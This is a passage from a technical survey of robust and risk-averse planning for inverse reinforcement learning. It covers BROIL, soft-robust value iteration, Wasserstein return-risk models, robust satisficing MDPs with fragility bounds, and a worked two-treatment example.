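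These comparisons favour PG-BROIL because the TrashBot and Boxing results use the best λ (0.8 and 0.3), which a user could not identify without knowing the true reward. The Reacher and Boxing results also come from only three training runs. Training was sometimes unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. PG-BROIL doesn't need an explicit transition model, but it can still exploit errors in P̂ if the trajectories come from a simulator built on P̂.

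### When the transition model varies too

In robust IRL, each posterior sample may include its own transition model Pᵢ and reward rᵢ. The same policy then has a different occupancy measure under each sample. Suppose a treatment cures a patient with probability q per attempt, and uncured patients stay in the same state. With γ = 0.9, always treating gives 1.82 discounted visits to that state if q = 0.5 and 5.26 if q = 0.1.

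Giving each sample its own uᵢ is not enough to repair BROIL's program. Without further constraints, the program would pick the best policy for each sample separately, as if the decision-maker knew which sample was true. To make all the samples share one policy, the program needs the constraint

uᵢ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ_a' uᵢ(s, a') for every sample i.

The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear, or even convex. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem is NP-hard even if the objective is only the mean return.

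If the policy must be deterministic, the difficult constraint becomes linear. Let π(s, a) be 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and require

uᵢ(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

No occupancy can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this constraint does not restrict the chosen action and rules out all the others. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle if it is small. Lobo and colleagues assume a known reward, but the program stays linear if each sample has its own rᵢ, so an analyst can pair each reward with the transition model that produced it. For the hospital data with 36 states and 4 treatments, 100 samples would require 14,400 occupancy variables, and the solver would have to search among about 5 × 10²¹ deterministic policies.

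The restriction to deterministic policies rules out hedges such as the coin toss in the three-state example, which gave a better guarantee than either action alone. But Lobo and colleagues note that randomizing treatments outside a clinical trial may be unethical.

### Fixed but unknown, or redrawn at every step

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues replace the sampled models with weighted averages of them. This effectively assumes that the environment draws a new transition model at every step. In the treatment example, suppose that a cure is worth 1 and that q = 0.5 and q = 0.1 are equally likely. A policy that always treats has a return of 0.91 if q = 0.5 and 0.53 if q = 0.1, so its mean return is 0.72. Under the average model, q = 0.3, its return is 0.81. The average model is too optimistic here because it keeps q at 0.3 even after several failures, when the treatment is probably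 the weak one.

Lobo and colleagues prove that if the prior is correct and the analyst maximizes the true posterior mean, the predicted return is right on average. If the objective includes CVaR, the policy does at least as well as predicted on average. In a small test with 5 states and 100 observations, planning with the observed frequencies consistently overestimated the return. Planning with the average model reduced this bias slightly, and treating the model as fixed but unknown removed it.

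The faster algorithm, soft-robust value iteration (SRVI), treats the soft-robust objective as a worst-case average over the samples. An adversary reweights the samples but must keep each weight between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/α times the original probability. SRVI lets the adversary choose the weights separately in each state, which makes the ambiguity set rectangular and the planning problem easy to solve. Its error bound can be too loose to be useful. In the treatment example with λ = 1, the bound on the average model's error is 62, while the actual error is 0.09.

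In a pest-control problem with 51 states, 5 pesticide options and 300 recorded transitions, planning with the average model gave the highest mean profit but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The two soft-robust algorithms offered better combinations of mean and CVaR than the earlier robust methods, including RSVF. In a cancer treatment simulator, SRVI did better than two competitors for suitable values of λ. Putting more weight on CVaR improved it on the 100 samples used for planning. The pattern was less clear on 50 new samples, so an analyst should check a policy on samples the planner has not used.

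### The return-risk model

Posterior samples can also give a misleading picture of how likely each reward is. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, guard against this by considering every reward distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance θ of a reference distribution. This distance is the smallest average change in the rewards that turns one distribution into the other. Their return-risk model maximizes a weighted sum of the worst-case mean and the worst-case value at risk. For a known transition model, it reduces to

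maximise μ · u − λθ ‖u‖ − (1 − λ) k ‖Σ^{1/2} u‖,

subject to the usual flow constraints. Here μ is the mean reward, Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards, and ‖Σ^{1/2} u‖ is the standard deviation of the policy's return. For a normal distribution and a 5% risk level, k is 1.64 when θ = 0 and grows with θ. Being unsure of the distribution thus has the same effect on the value at risk as choosing a stricter risk level.

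Ruan and colleagues prefer value at risk because it is easier to estimate from a few samples when extreme rewards are common. However, their return-risk model does not directly account for how bad the cases beyond the cutoff are. Its formula also relies on a bell-shaped reference distribution, while IRL posteriors often contain separate groups of rewards that explain the same behaviour. In tests with 100 to 500 reward samples, the model did at least as well as BROIL and three other methods on both the mean and the value at risk, but BROIL is designed to maximize CVaR rather than value at risk.

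To also account for transition risk, Ruan and colleagues compute the return-risk score under each sampled transition model, then take a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR of these scores. They use the same binary variables as Lobo and colleagues to require one policy across all samples, so this version also works only for deterministic policies. It uses the same reward distribution for every transition model, although in IRL the inferred rewards depend on the transition model. The experiments tested only the version with a known transition model.

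### Unknown parameters and random outcomes

All the objectives above apply CVaR or value at risk to expected returns under uncertain rewards or transition models. Applying CVaR to the chance outcomes of individual trajectories instead can reverse a decision. Suppose drug D certainly works for 60% of patients, while drug E works for either 50% or 80%, with equal probability. With α = 0.5:

| | Drug D | Drug E | Better choice |
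|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over the unknown success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | D |
| CVaR over individual patients, using the average success rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | E |

CVaR over the success rate favours D because its rate is certain, while CVaR over patients favours E because fewer patients are likely to fail treatment. CVaR over patients is also harder to plan for, because the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier method that took two hours on a grid about the same size as one BROIL solved in two minutes.

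CVaR over outcomes is also very sensitive to errors in the transition model. Ni and Lai give an example in which the return is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is at most α, the CVaR is 1 − p/α. With α = 0.05, changing p from 0.03 to 0.02 raises the mean by 0.01 but the CVaR by 0.20, a factor of 1/α = 20 larger.

A learner can also infer rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. In one such setting, the learner compares its own trajectory with a fixed reference in each episode, and an adversary may flip some of the answers. In the upper bound on the learner's total shortfall, the term for estimating the transitions grows with 1/α, while the main term for estimating the reward from unaltered answers grows only with 1/√α. In a simulation with α = 0.2, having to learn the transition probabilities raised the average shortfall over 6,000 episodes from about 2,650 to 3,600.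 Because the 1/α term comes from an upper bound, it does not prove that every learner's shortfall must grow at that rate.

BROIL is less directly exposed to this problem. If an error in P̂ changes a policy's return by at most 0.1 under every reward sample, it changes the CVaR by at most 0.1, however small α is. But an error in P̂ during reward inference can also change the probabilities of the bad samples, and CVaR magnifies errors in those probabilities. In the opening example with α = 0.1, if the true probability of the bad reward is 6% instead of 5%, the new treatment's mean return falls by 0.4 and its CVaR falls by 4, from −10 to −14.

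### Cautious learners and risk-averse experts

BROIL makes the learner cautious about uncertainty in the reward, but the expert may also have been cautious about chance outcomes. Suppose a surgeon could operate, with a 90% chance of a result worth 10 and a 10% chance of a complication that costs 20. The average is 7, but the surgeon instead chooses a drug that is reliably worth 5. An IRL method that assumes the surgeon maximizes the average will infer that the complication costs at least 40. If BROIL then plans with this inflated cost, its policy will combine the surgeon's caution about outcomes with BROIL's caution about the reward.

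Some methods model the expert's attitude to risk instead. Brown and colleagues describe several that assume the expert is risk-averse and try to match its risk profile. Distributional IRL, a method from 2025, learns a distribution over rewards and compares whole distributions of returns rather than only their averages, so it can represent an expert who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. These methods can help explain cautious behaviour, but copying the expert's caution does not protect a learner that has inferred the wrong reward. RAIL, the risk-averse method in the PG-BROIL experiments, guards against unlucky trajectories under a single learned reward, and collected the least trash in TrashBot.

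## Setting the degree of robustness by a performance target

Worst-case planning needs a radius, and risk-sensitive planning needs a tail fraction α and a weight λ. Few users know how to set these parameters, but many can say what return would be good enough. Robust satisficing uses that return as the performance target τ. It requires the policy to reach τ under the nominal model P̂, and limits how far the return can fall below τ per unit of distance between the true transition model and P̂.

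### Fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, state the idea for general optimization problems with uncertain data. For a policy and a transition model, it becomes

minimise k ≥ 0
subject to R(π, P) ≥ τ − k Δ(P, P̂) for every transition model P,

where Δ is a distance between models. The smallest k that works for a policy is its fragility. A policy that reaches the target under every model has fragility 0. One that misses the target under P̂ has infinite fragility, because the distance there is zero and no k can make up the shortfall.

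Suppose policy A returns 10 under P̂, and its worst return falls by 8 for each unit of distance from P̂. Policy B returns 8 under P̂, and its worst return falls by 3 per unit. The distance is at most 2, and the target return is 7.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return under P̂ | 10 | 8 |
| Worst return within distance 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Worst return within distance 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Largest distance at which 7 is still guaranteed | 0.375 | 0.333 |
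| Fragility at target 7 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

A worst-case planner chooses A if the radius is 0.3 and B if it is 0.5. Robust satisficing chooses B, because A's return can fall to −6 at distance 2, which is 13 below the target of 7. With a target of 9, only A would qualify.

The user gives up some return under P̂, but part of that return may not be real, because planners tend to pick policies whose return is overestimated because of errors in P̂. Long and colleagues, following earlier work, call this the optimizer's curse, and it is one of their reasons for setting the target below the nominal optimum.

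Fragility also gives a probabilistic guarantee. For any distance d, the probability that the return falls below τ − kd is at most the probability that the true model is further than d from P̂. A lower k therefore improves the guarantee at every confidence level, so the user does not have to choose a level before planning.

### Simon, info-gap theory and worst-case analysis

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people facing complicated decisions look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) quotes his 1978 Nobel speech, in which he contrasted optimal solutions for a simplified world with satisfactory solutions for a more realistic one.

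The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim added robustness to this idea when he developed info-gap theory, which ranks decisions by how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. In the example, the estimate can be off by up to 0.375 for A and 0.333 for B, so A ranks higher.

Critics object that the info-gap model is ordinary worst-case analysis under another name. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that it is a special case of maximin, the classical rule of choosing the decision with the best worst case. In his proof, the planner picks both a decision and a radius, and the payoff is the radius if the result is acceptable and zero otherwise. Maximizing the worst payoff then gives the info-gap choice.

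Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two methods can lead to different decisions. In the example, a planner who believes the radius is 0.5 chooses B to maximize the worst return, but chooses A if the requirement is a return of 7, because A delivers 7 over a wider range of models. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable radius. The two positions are compatible because Sniedovich's proof changes the payoff, while Ben-Haim's comparison keeps it fixed.

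Sniedovich's other objection, which matters more in practice, is that info-gap robustness is local. It depends only on the models near the estimate, up to the point where the result first becomes unacceptable, so in the example it ignores A's possible fall to −6. Ben-Haim answers that the theory considers sets of every size, but the ranking still depends only on that first failure. Long and colleagues' definition of fragility covers the whole range of models. However, it also measures distance from P̂, so it offers little protection if P̂ is far from the truth, as in the example with unrecorded blood pressure.

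### Target or radius

For some problems, setting a target can give the same solutions as setting a radius. Let g(x, k) be the worst expected cost of decision x over all distributions, after subtracting k for each unit of distance between the distribution and the data. Robust optimization with a Wasserstein radius r trades g against k by minimizing g(x, k) + kr, while robust satisficing with a target τ does so by minimizing k subject to g(x, k) ≤ τ. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 result that for convex problems of this kind, suitable choices of r and τ give the same solution.

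Long and colleagues give an example that result doesn't cover, with a set of possible demands instead of distributions. A company can stock several locations in advance or pay double for emergency deliveries. If total demand is at most what one location could need, in the worst case that demand always falls at a location without stock, so the robust plan is to stock nothing. The robust satisficing plan includes some stock for any positive cost target.

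Even when the solutions coincide, the user still has to choose a radius or a target, and the better choice depends on what the user knows about the shift to the new environment. Li and colleagues bound the extra loss in that environment. For robust satisficing, the bound includes the fragility times the size of the shift, plus a penalty for accepting a weaker target. For robust optimization, it includes the distance from the ambiguity set to the new environment, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. In their analysis, a radius works better when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while a target can work better when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

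These results concern one-stage decisions, but they suggest using a radius for sampling error in a transition model, because transition counts give a direct estimate of its size. There is no such estimate for the error introduced by moving to another hospital, so a target may be easier to set in that case. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) also reports experiments in which robust satisficing was less sensitive to the choice of target than robust optimization was to the choice of radius.

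### Robust satisficing MDPs

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, apply the idea to the linear program over occupancy measures. For nonnegative rewards, their program is

minimise Σ_s w_s k_s
subject to r · u ≥ τ, u ≥ 0, k ≥ 0 and, for every state s and every transition model P,
Σ_a u(s, a) − p₀(s) − γ Σ_{s',a} P(s | s', a) u(s', a) ≤ k_s ℓ(P, P̂).

The left-hand side of the last constraint is the flow violation, the number of visits to s in u minus the number possible under P. Under P̂ the distance ℓ is zero, so u cannot include more visits to s than are possible. Under another model the excess can grow in proportion to the distance, at rate k_s. The weights w_s are usually all 1. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy, as before.

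The target can be anything from 0 to the nominal optimum, the highest return possible under P̂. No u satisfies the constraints if the target is higher. If the target equals the nominal optimum, only policies that are optimal under P̂ meet it, so the program returns the ordinary plan. A target of 0 restricts nothing, so the program can set u to zero everywhere, which makes every k_s zero but means that u doesn't define a policy. Ruan and colleagues used targets between 50% and 100% of the nominal optimum.

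Lowering τ admits more candidates for u, so the smallest possible Σ w_s k_s cannot rise. The sum can be lowered by choosing a policy that relies less on uncertain transitions, or by keeping the same policy and counting fewer visits, which the program allows because the flow constraint is an inequality. For example, multiplying the nominal optimum's u by 0.9 meets a target of 90% and lowers every k_s by at least 10% without changing the policy, so a lower target does not always lead to a more cautious policy.

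How much the policy changes depends on the distance ℓ. Suppose ℓ is the largest change in any single transition probability, as in Ruan and colleagues' fast solver. If the flows balance exactly under P̂, then k_s is γ times the total u of the state-action pairs that can lead to s. When every transition is possible, this total is 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, so all policies are equally fragile. The program can then lower the fragility only by counting fewer visits.

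If ℓ is instead the L1 distance summed over all state-action pairs, k_s is γ/2 times the largest single u(s', a') among the pairs that can lead to s. This choice of ℓ favours policies that spread their visits over several actions, even if the data on some of those actions are poor. For example, the earlier expert chose one action 993 times and another 7 times. If P̂ and the reward are the same for both actions, an even split between them has the lowest fragility, although almost nothing is known about the second action.

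The program works with any norm, so an analyst can correct this by weighting each row's error by the square root of the row's count. The rare action's share then falls from 50% to about 8%.

### Solving the program

The program has one flow constraint for every transition model, so it has infinitely many. Ruan and colleagues reduce it to a finite program in three steps:

1. For a fixed u and s, find the P that comes closest to breaking the constraint. This is the P that minimizes the inflow to s plus k_s times the distance from P̂.
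2. Replace this minimization with its dual, a maximization with the same optimal value. The dual has a variable x_s(s', a') for each row of P, because the row must sum to 1, and a variable y_s(s', a', s'') ≥ 0 for each entry, because probabilities cannot be negative.
3. The constraint holds for every P if some x_s and y_s satisfy it, so add them to the list of unknowns.

At the optimum, k_s is the size of the vector with entries

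γ u(s', a') · 1[s'' = s] + x_s(s', a') − y_s(s', a', s''),

measured in the norm dual to ℓ. The flow constraint remains only for P̂, with the expected value of y_s under P̂ added to its left-hand side. This is a conic program, a type of convex problem that commercial solvers can handle. For the two distances above, it is an ordinary linear program. Ruan and colleagues also derive a convex program for the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

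The finite program is still large. With S states and A actions it has about S³A dual variables, or roughly 187,000 for the hospital data with 36 states and 4 treatments. The fast solver therefore treats the problem as a game against an adversary. For each state s, the adversary chooses a transition model P_s and a multiplier m_s for the flow violation, with m_s ℓ(P_s, P̂) ≤ w_s. It can use a large multiplier only if its model is close to P̂. The solver repeats these steps:

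1. Move u a short distance in the direction that lowers the total weighted violation, while keeping u ≥ 0 and r · u ≥ τ. Sorting a list of breakpoints solves this step exactly.
2. Extrapolate from the last two values of u. Against this point, update the adversary separately for each state, with a one-dimensional search for m_s and a quick calculation for each row of P_s.
3. Average all the values of u so far, and stop when u barely changes.

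The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Since the second step takes most of the time, Ruan and colleagues also tried updating the adversary for only two random states per round, or usually for just one row of one state's model. The table gives average times in seconds on 20 random problems with equal numbers of states and actions. Gurobi is a commercial solver.

| States and actions | Gurobi | Full update | Two states per round | Usually one row per round | Robust MDP in Gurobi |
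|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 13 | 60.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 17 | 552.4 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 |

On the largest problems, updating two states per round was almost 200 times faster than Gurobi. But the fast versions stopped once they came within 5% of Gurobi's answer, and a user would not have that answer to compare against. The last column also overstates how slow robust MDPs are, since specialized value iteration solves common versions quickly. Ruan and colleagues list the lack of such a method for robust satisficing MDPs as a limitation, and they leave continuous states to future work. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* minimizes fragility for neural networks with a gradient method, but its experiments include image classification rather than sequential decisions.

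### What the river-swim test measured

In the river-swim problem, a swimmer moves left or right among ten positions. The right end has the highest reward, 15 per step, and γ is 0.85. Ruan and colleagues planned with the true transition model, then tested each policy on 1,000 altered versions of that model. They compared each method's predicted return with the median return in the tests. The last column is the sum of the prediction and the median difference. The distributionally robust MDP allows for errors in the distribution of transition models.

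| Method and setting | Predicted return | Median difference from prediction | Median return in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan (target 100% or radius 0) | 58.6 | −4.4 | 54.2 |
| Target 90% | 52.7 | +0.9 | 53.6 |
| Target 80% | 46.9 | +6.1 | 53.0 |
| Target 50% | 29.3 | +23.6 | 52.9 |
| Robust MDP, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | +15.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust MDP, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | +43.0 | 54.3 |
| Distributionally robust MDP, radius 0.3 | 41.0 | +12.9 | 53.9 |
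| Distributionally robust MDP, radius 1.5 | 17.3 | +35.9 | 53.2 |

The target of 90% gave a much better prediction than the robust MDPs did, but not a higher return. All the median returns lie between 52.9 and 54.3, and the ordinary plan did as well as any method. The robust MDP's median return hardly changed with the radius, which suggests that a larger radius mainly lowered the prediction and left the policy much the same.

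The accurate prediction is also weak evidence for the method, because the prediction is the target that the user entered. If a user had kept the ordinary plan and announced 90% of its predicted return, that figure would have been 1.5 below the median, compared with 0.9 for robust satisficing. A target of 50% was 23.6 too low. The results for machine replacement and a grid world had the same pattern. In the grid world, the median return was 53.4 with a target of 90% and 53.3 with a robust radius of 0.3, although the predictions were 50.3 and 26.6.

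A separate experiment gives better evidence about returns. Ruan and colleagues planned with models estimated from 10 to 140 observed transitions, or from a very large sample. They chose the two best settings for each method by cross-validation, then ran each policy on 5,000 new trajectories of 100 steps. In the river-swim problem, robust satisficing had the highest average return in most cases, and also the highest 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles. Its selected targets were 80% and 85% of the nominal optimum. These results support the method for small datasets, provided the user can select the target well. All these experiments gave the planner the rewards, so they do not test IRL.

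### A guarantee on the return

The program limits flow violations, whereas a user cares about the return. A bound on the return follows from the constraints. Let π be the policy read off from u, and let V(s) be its value in state s under some transition model P. Since the rewards are nonnegative, V(s) is too. Multiply the flow constraint for each state by V(s) and add them up:

Σ_s V(s) u(s) − Σ_s p₀(s) V(s) − γ Σ_{s',a} u(s', a) Σ_s P(s | s', a) V(s) ≤ ℓ(P, P̂) Σ_s k_s V(s),

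where u(s) is the total over actions. The second sum on the left is the policy's return R(π, P). By the definition of V, the first sum equals r · u plus the third term, so the first and third terms together leave r · u. This gives

R(π, P) ≥ r · u − ℓ(P, P̂) Σ_s k_s V(s).

No value can exceed r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward, and r · u is at least τ. Therefore

R(π, P) ≥ τ − ℓ(P, P̂) · r_max / (1 − γ) · Σ_s k_s.

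When the weights are 1, the program minimizes the sum in this bound. The fragility of the return, as Long and colleagues define it, is at most r_max / (1 − γ) times that sum.

The bound holds for every transition model, but it can be very loose. The three-state example shows this with γ = 0.9, p = 0.7, one action in each state other than the start, and the summed L1 distance. Always taking action 1 gives k_s values of 1.49 for the start state and 2.37 for each of the other two. With τ set to the nominal optimum of 3.32, the bound falls by 62 per unit of distance, so it is negative beyond a distance of about 0.05. If p is really 0.6, the distance is 0.2 and the bound is −9.1, while the actual return is 2.84.

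Much of the looseness comes from treating every state as if it lost visits at once. When P moves probability away from the good state, the bad state gains the same amount. The total of the flow violations does not depend on P and is never positive, so the smallest value V_min can be subtracted from every V(s):

R(π, P) ≥ τ − ℓ(P, P̂) Σ_s k_s (V(s) − V_min).

If the analyst also knows that the good and bad states always lead back to the start, the model can be wrong only about the outcome of action 1. The two states' values then differ by exactly 1, and the bound falls by 2.37 per unit of distance. At p = 0.6 the bound is 2.84, which equals the exact return. Knowing which transitions are certain can therefore make the guarantee useful where the general formula is not.

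### A target across reward samples

In IRL, the reward r is uncertain too. No published method appears to combine a performance target, posterior samples of the reward and protection against errors in P̂. Ni and Lai use CVaR with confidence sets for both rewards and transitions, and Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the dynamics together. Neither method has a performance target, nor does the return-risk model of Ruan and colleagues. The following derivation from BROIL and robust satisficing MDPs is new and has not been tested in experiments.

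Take BROIL's reward samples rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and replace the constraint r · u ≥ τ with the requirement that the CVaR of the returns rᵢ · u is at least τ:

σ − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ ≥ τ,

with the same threshold σ and the same constraints on the shortfalls zᵢ as in BROIL. These constraints are linear, so the whole program is still conic. The highest feasible target is now the best CVaR under P̂, which is what BROIL finds when λ = 0.

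The return guarantee carries over. For each sample, the argument above gives

Rᵢ(π, P) ≥ rᵢ · u − ε, where ε = ℓ(P, P̂) · r_max / (1 − γ) · Σ_s k_s,

and r_max is the largest reward in any sample. The flow constraints do not involve the reward, so ε is the same for every sample. Lowering every return by at most ε lowers the average of the worst returns by at most ε. The CVaR under P is therefore at least τ − ε, however small α is. The same argument works for the mean and for the soft-robust objective.

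The samples must be nonnegative, because otherwise the program could meet the target by leaving visits with negative rewards out of u. Adding a constant to every sample can make them all nonnegative, but it loosens the bound. For example, shifting rewards from [−1, 1] to [0, 2] doubles r_max.

A more serious gap is that the reward samples usually come from a posterior computed under P̂. The guarantee covers a range of P but holds the samples fixed, even though a different P would have produced different samples. In the three-state example, if the true p is 0.4 rather than the estimated 0.7, the samples rank the good and bad states in the wrong order. The policy could then meet its guarantee under every sampled reward and still perform badly under the true reward.

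The gap narrows if the analyst infers each reward rᵢ under its own sampled transition model Pᵢ and keeps the two together, as suggested earlier. The program can keep P̂ in the flow constraints and use these rewards in the CVaR constraint. Applying the bound to each pair gives

Rᵢ(π, Pᵢ) ≥ rᵢ · u − ℓ(Pᵢ, P̂) · r_max / (1 − γ) · Σ_s k_s.

The CVaR across the pairs is then at least τ minus r_max / (1 − γ) · Σ_s k_s times the average of the largest fraction α of the distances. The policy can be stochastic, unlike in the mixed-integer program of Lobo and colleagues. But the bound is as loose as before, and the reward samples still depend on the assumption that the expert knew the dynamics.

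*The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) handles estimated parameters differently, in a setting outside IRL. It first solves for the fragility at the desired target. It then minimizes the effect of estimation error, subject to the fragility at a less ambitious "guarding" target staying below the fragility found in the first step. An IRL version could require one return under the mean reward and a lower one across the uncertain samples, but it would need a way to measure errors in the reward.

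### Where the target comes from

In some applications the target has a natural meaning. Saday and colleagues discuss insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, who often misestimate the carbohydrates in their meals. Choosing a radius would require a plausible range for the distribution of those errors. The target corresponds to the safe range of blood glucose that clinicians already use.

An inferred reward has no such units, since multiplying it by 10 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. One solution is to set τ as a share of the nominal optimum, as Long et al. and Ruan et al. do. This removes the effect of scaling the reward, but not of adding a constant to it. In the three-state example, 90% of the optimum is 2.98, which rules out always taking action 2. Adding 10 to every reward raises the optimum to 103.32, and 90% of that is 92.98. Every policy now returns more than 100,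 so the target no longer rules any out, although the preferences are the same.

Setting the target as a share of the improvement over a baseline policy avoids this problem. In the original example, choosing between the two actions with a fair coin returns 2.37, so 90% of the improvement gives a target of 3.22. Adding 10 to every reward raises the baseline, the target and the optimum by 100 each. An analyst who uses reward samples should also put them on a common scale first, because otherwise the samples with the largest numbers dominate the CVaR.

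The analyst can also set the target relative to the expert by subtracting the expert's return from the policy's return under each reward sample rᵢ, as BROIL's regret version does, and requiring the CVaR of rᵢ · (u − u_E) to be at least τ. With a target of 0, the policy must do as well as the expert on average over the worst samples, while a target of −1 allows a loss of 1. If the expert's visit totals u_E come from a few trajectories, a target of 0 may be unreachable under P̂, so a slightly negative target is safer. The return guarantee still applies, but it compares the policy with the return the expert earned in the demonstrations, not with what the expert would earn under a new transition model.

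*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) questions whether matching the expert's average is enough. It assumes that each demonstration was acceptable to the demonstrator, by a standard that may vary with skill, fatigue or conditions. Suppose a driver accepts a 30-minute trip in snow but only a 10-minute trip in good weather. A policy that always takes 20 minutes matches the average of these two trips, but is unacceptably slow in good weather.

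The method never estimates these standards. It describes each trajectory by cost features, such as a lunar lander's distance from the landing pad and its angular velocity, for which lower is always better. For feature k, it compares the learner's trajectory ξ with a demonstration ξ_E using

max(α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ_E)) + 1, 0),

where α_k sets the required margin and has nothing to do with the tail fraction. The sum over features is called the subdominance. If it is zero, the learner beat the demonstration on every feature by at least 1/α_k. The trajectory is then acceptable under any cost that gives these features positive weights, whatever the demonstrator's threshold was. Training repeats three steps:

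1. Run the current policy on each task.
2. Find the demonstrations and features on which the policy does not yet have the required margin.
3. Update the policy by policy gradient to reduce the subdominance.

A variant of the method compares short sections of trajectories, so it can learn from the good parts of an otherwise poor demonstration. In the experiments, the method produced guaranteed-acceptable trajectories much more often than existing imitation methods did, and its true returns were competitive.

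The guarantee depends on the features including everything the demonstrator cares about. It also covers only the trajectories the policy produces, so it does not protect against errors in P̂ if training takes place in an estimated simulator. Using separate features could still help a robust planner that works with occupancy measures. If the reward is a positive combination of known features, the analyst can replace the single target with one linear constraint per feature, requiring the policy's discounted total under P̂ to be at least as good as the demonstrator's. Any policy that meets all these constraints at least matches the demonstrator's average under every such reward, and the analyst needs no reward samples drawn under P̂. However, this average is the standard considered too weak in focused satisficing, and if the demonstrator was efficient, the constraints may leave little room to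 choose a less fragile policy.

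## One small decision solved under every objective

Suppose a doctor can offer patients one of two treatments. Action A is an operation that cures the patient (reward 1) with probability p and otherwise does nothing (reward 0). Action C is a drug that always leaves the patient with mild symptoms. The reward θ for mild symptoms is unknown, with a uniform prior over 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the records, 16 of 20 operations succeeded, so the estimate of p is p̂ = 0.8. An expert who knows p made this decision four times and chose A three times.

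The decision has a single step, so the Q-values are just p for A and θ for C. A Boltzmann expert with β = 5 chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−5(p − θ))).

The expert's one choice of C is not necessarily a mistake. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, the formula is the same, but such a choice reflects something the expert saw and the analyst did not.

### The nominal choice

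At p = 0.8 and θ = 0.3, the expert chooses A 92% of the time. The likelihood of three A's and one C, in a given order, is then 0.924³ × 0.076 = 0.060. Since the four values of θ have equal prior probability, dividing each likelihood by their total gives the posterior:

| θ | Chance that the expert chooses A | Likelihood of the four choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
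| 0.5 | 82% | 0.100 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 0.091 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 38% | 0.033 | 0.12 |

The posterior mean of θ is 0.569, so a planner who trusts p̂ chooses A, which is worth 0.8. Choosing A loses something only if θ = 0.9. Its expected loss relative to the better action is 0.012, compared with 0.243 for C.

### The worst case with the rewards held fixed

With two outcomes and 20 trials, setting the L1 bound 2 exp(−10ε²) to 0.1 for 90% confidence gives a radius of ε = 0.547. Probability equal to half this radius can move from success to failure, so p may be as low as 0.526. Mardia and colleagues also state a sharper bound that depends on the true distribution, but it is barely tighter when p is close to one half.

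A's guaranteed return is therefore 0.526. If the posterior over θ is unchanged, C is still worth 0.569, so the worst-case planner chooses C. Compared with A, this choice gains 0.043 if p is 0.526 but loses 0.231 if p is 0.8.

The choice also depends on how much data there is and how the analyst builds the ambiguity set. With 24 successes in 30 trials, the same bound would allow p to fall only to 0.577, and A would win. A also wins with the original 20 trials if the analyst uses a credible set of the kind Petrik and Russell describe. With a uniform prior, the 90% set extends down only to about 0.63, and the posterior probability that p is below 0.526 is 0.7%.

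### Inferring the reward again

The worst-case calculation combines p = 0.526 with rewards inferred at p = 0.8. These don't fit together if the expert knows p. An expert who knew that p was 0.526 and valued C at 0.569 would choose A only 45% of the time. Repeating the inference at p = 0.526 gives a different posterior:

| θ | Chance that the expert chooses A | Posterior at p = 0.526 | Posterior at p = 0.8 |
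|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The mean of θ falls to 0.415, and A wins again with 0.526.

The expert's choices are informative only about the difference between p and θ. A Boltzmann expert with β = 5 who chooses A three times out of four has log-odds of ln 3 = 1.10, so θ must be about 1.10 / 5 = 0.22 below p. That puts θ near 0.58 if p = 0.8, and near 0.31 if p = 0.526. If A is less reliable than the analyst thought, the same choices imply that C is worth less too. A remains a better choice than C until p drops below about 0.36, where θ can't fall much further because the prior excludes values under 0.3.

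A planner should therefore pair each plausible p with the rewards it implies. A is still the best choice under the worst such pair. It is also the best choice on average over the joint posterior with a uniform prior on p, where A is worth 0.78 and C is worth 0.56.

The demonstrations also provide a little evidence about p itself. They are 1.4 times as likely at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.526, while the operation records are 26 times as likely.

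### Caution about the reward

The posterior probability of θ = 0.3 is 0.21, so the worst 20% of rewards all have this value, and the CVaR of choosing C is 0.3. (Brown and colleagues would write this tail as α = 0.8, because their α is one minus the tail fraction.) A is worth 0.8 under every reward sample because its return does not depend on θ. For any weight λ on the mean, the soft-robust score of C lies between 0.3 and 0.569, so the planner chooses A.

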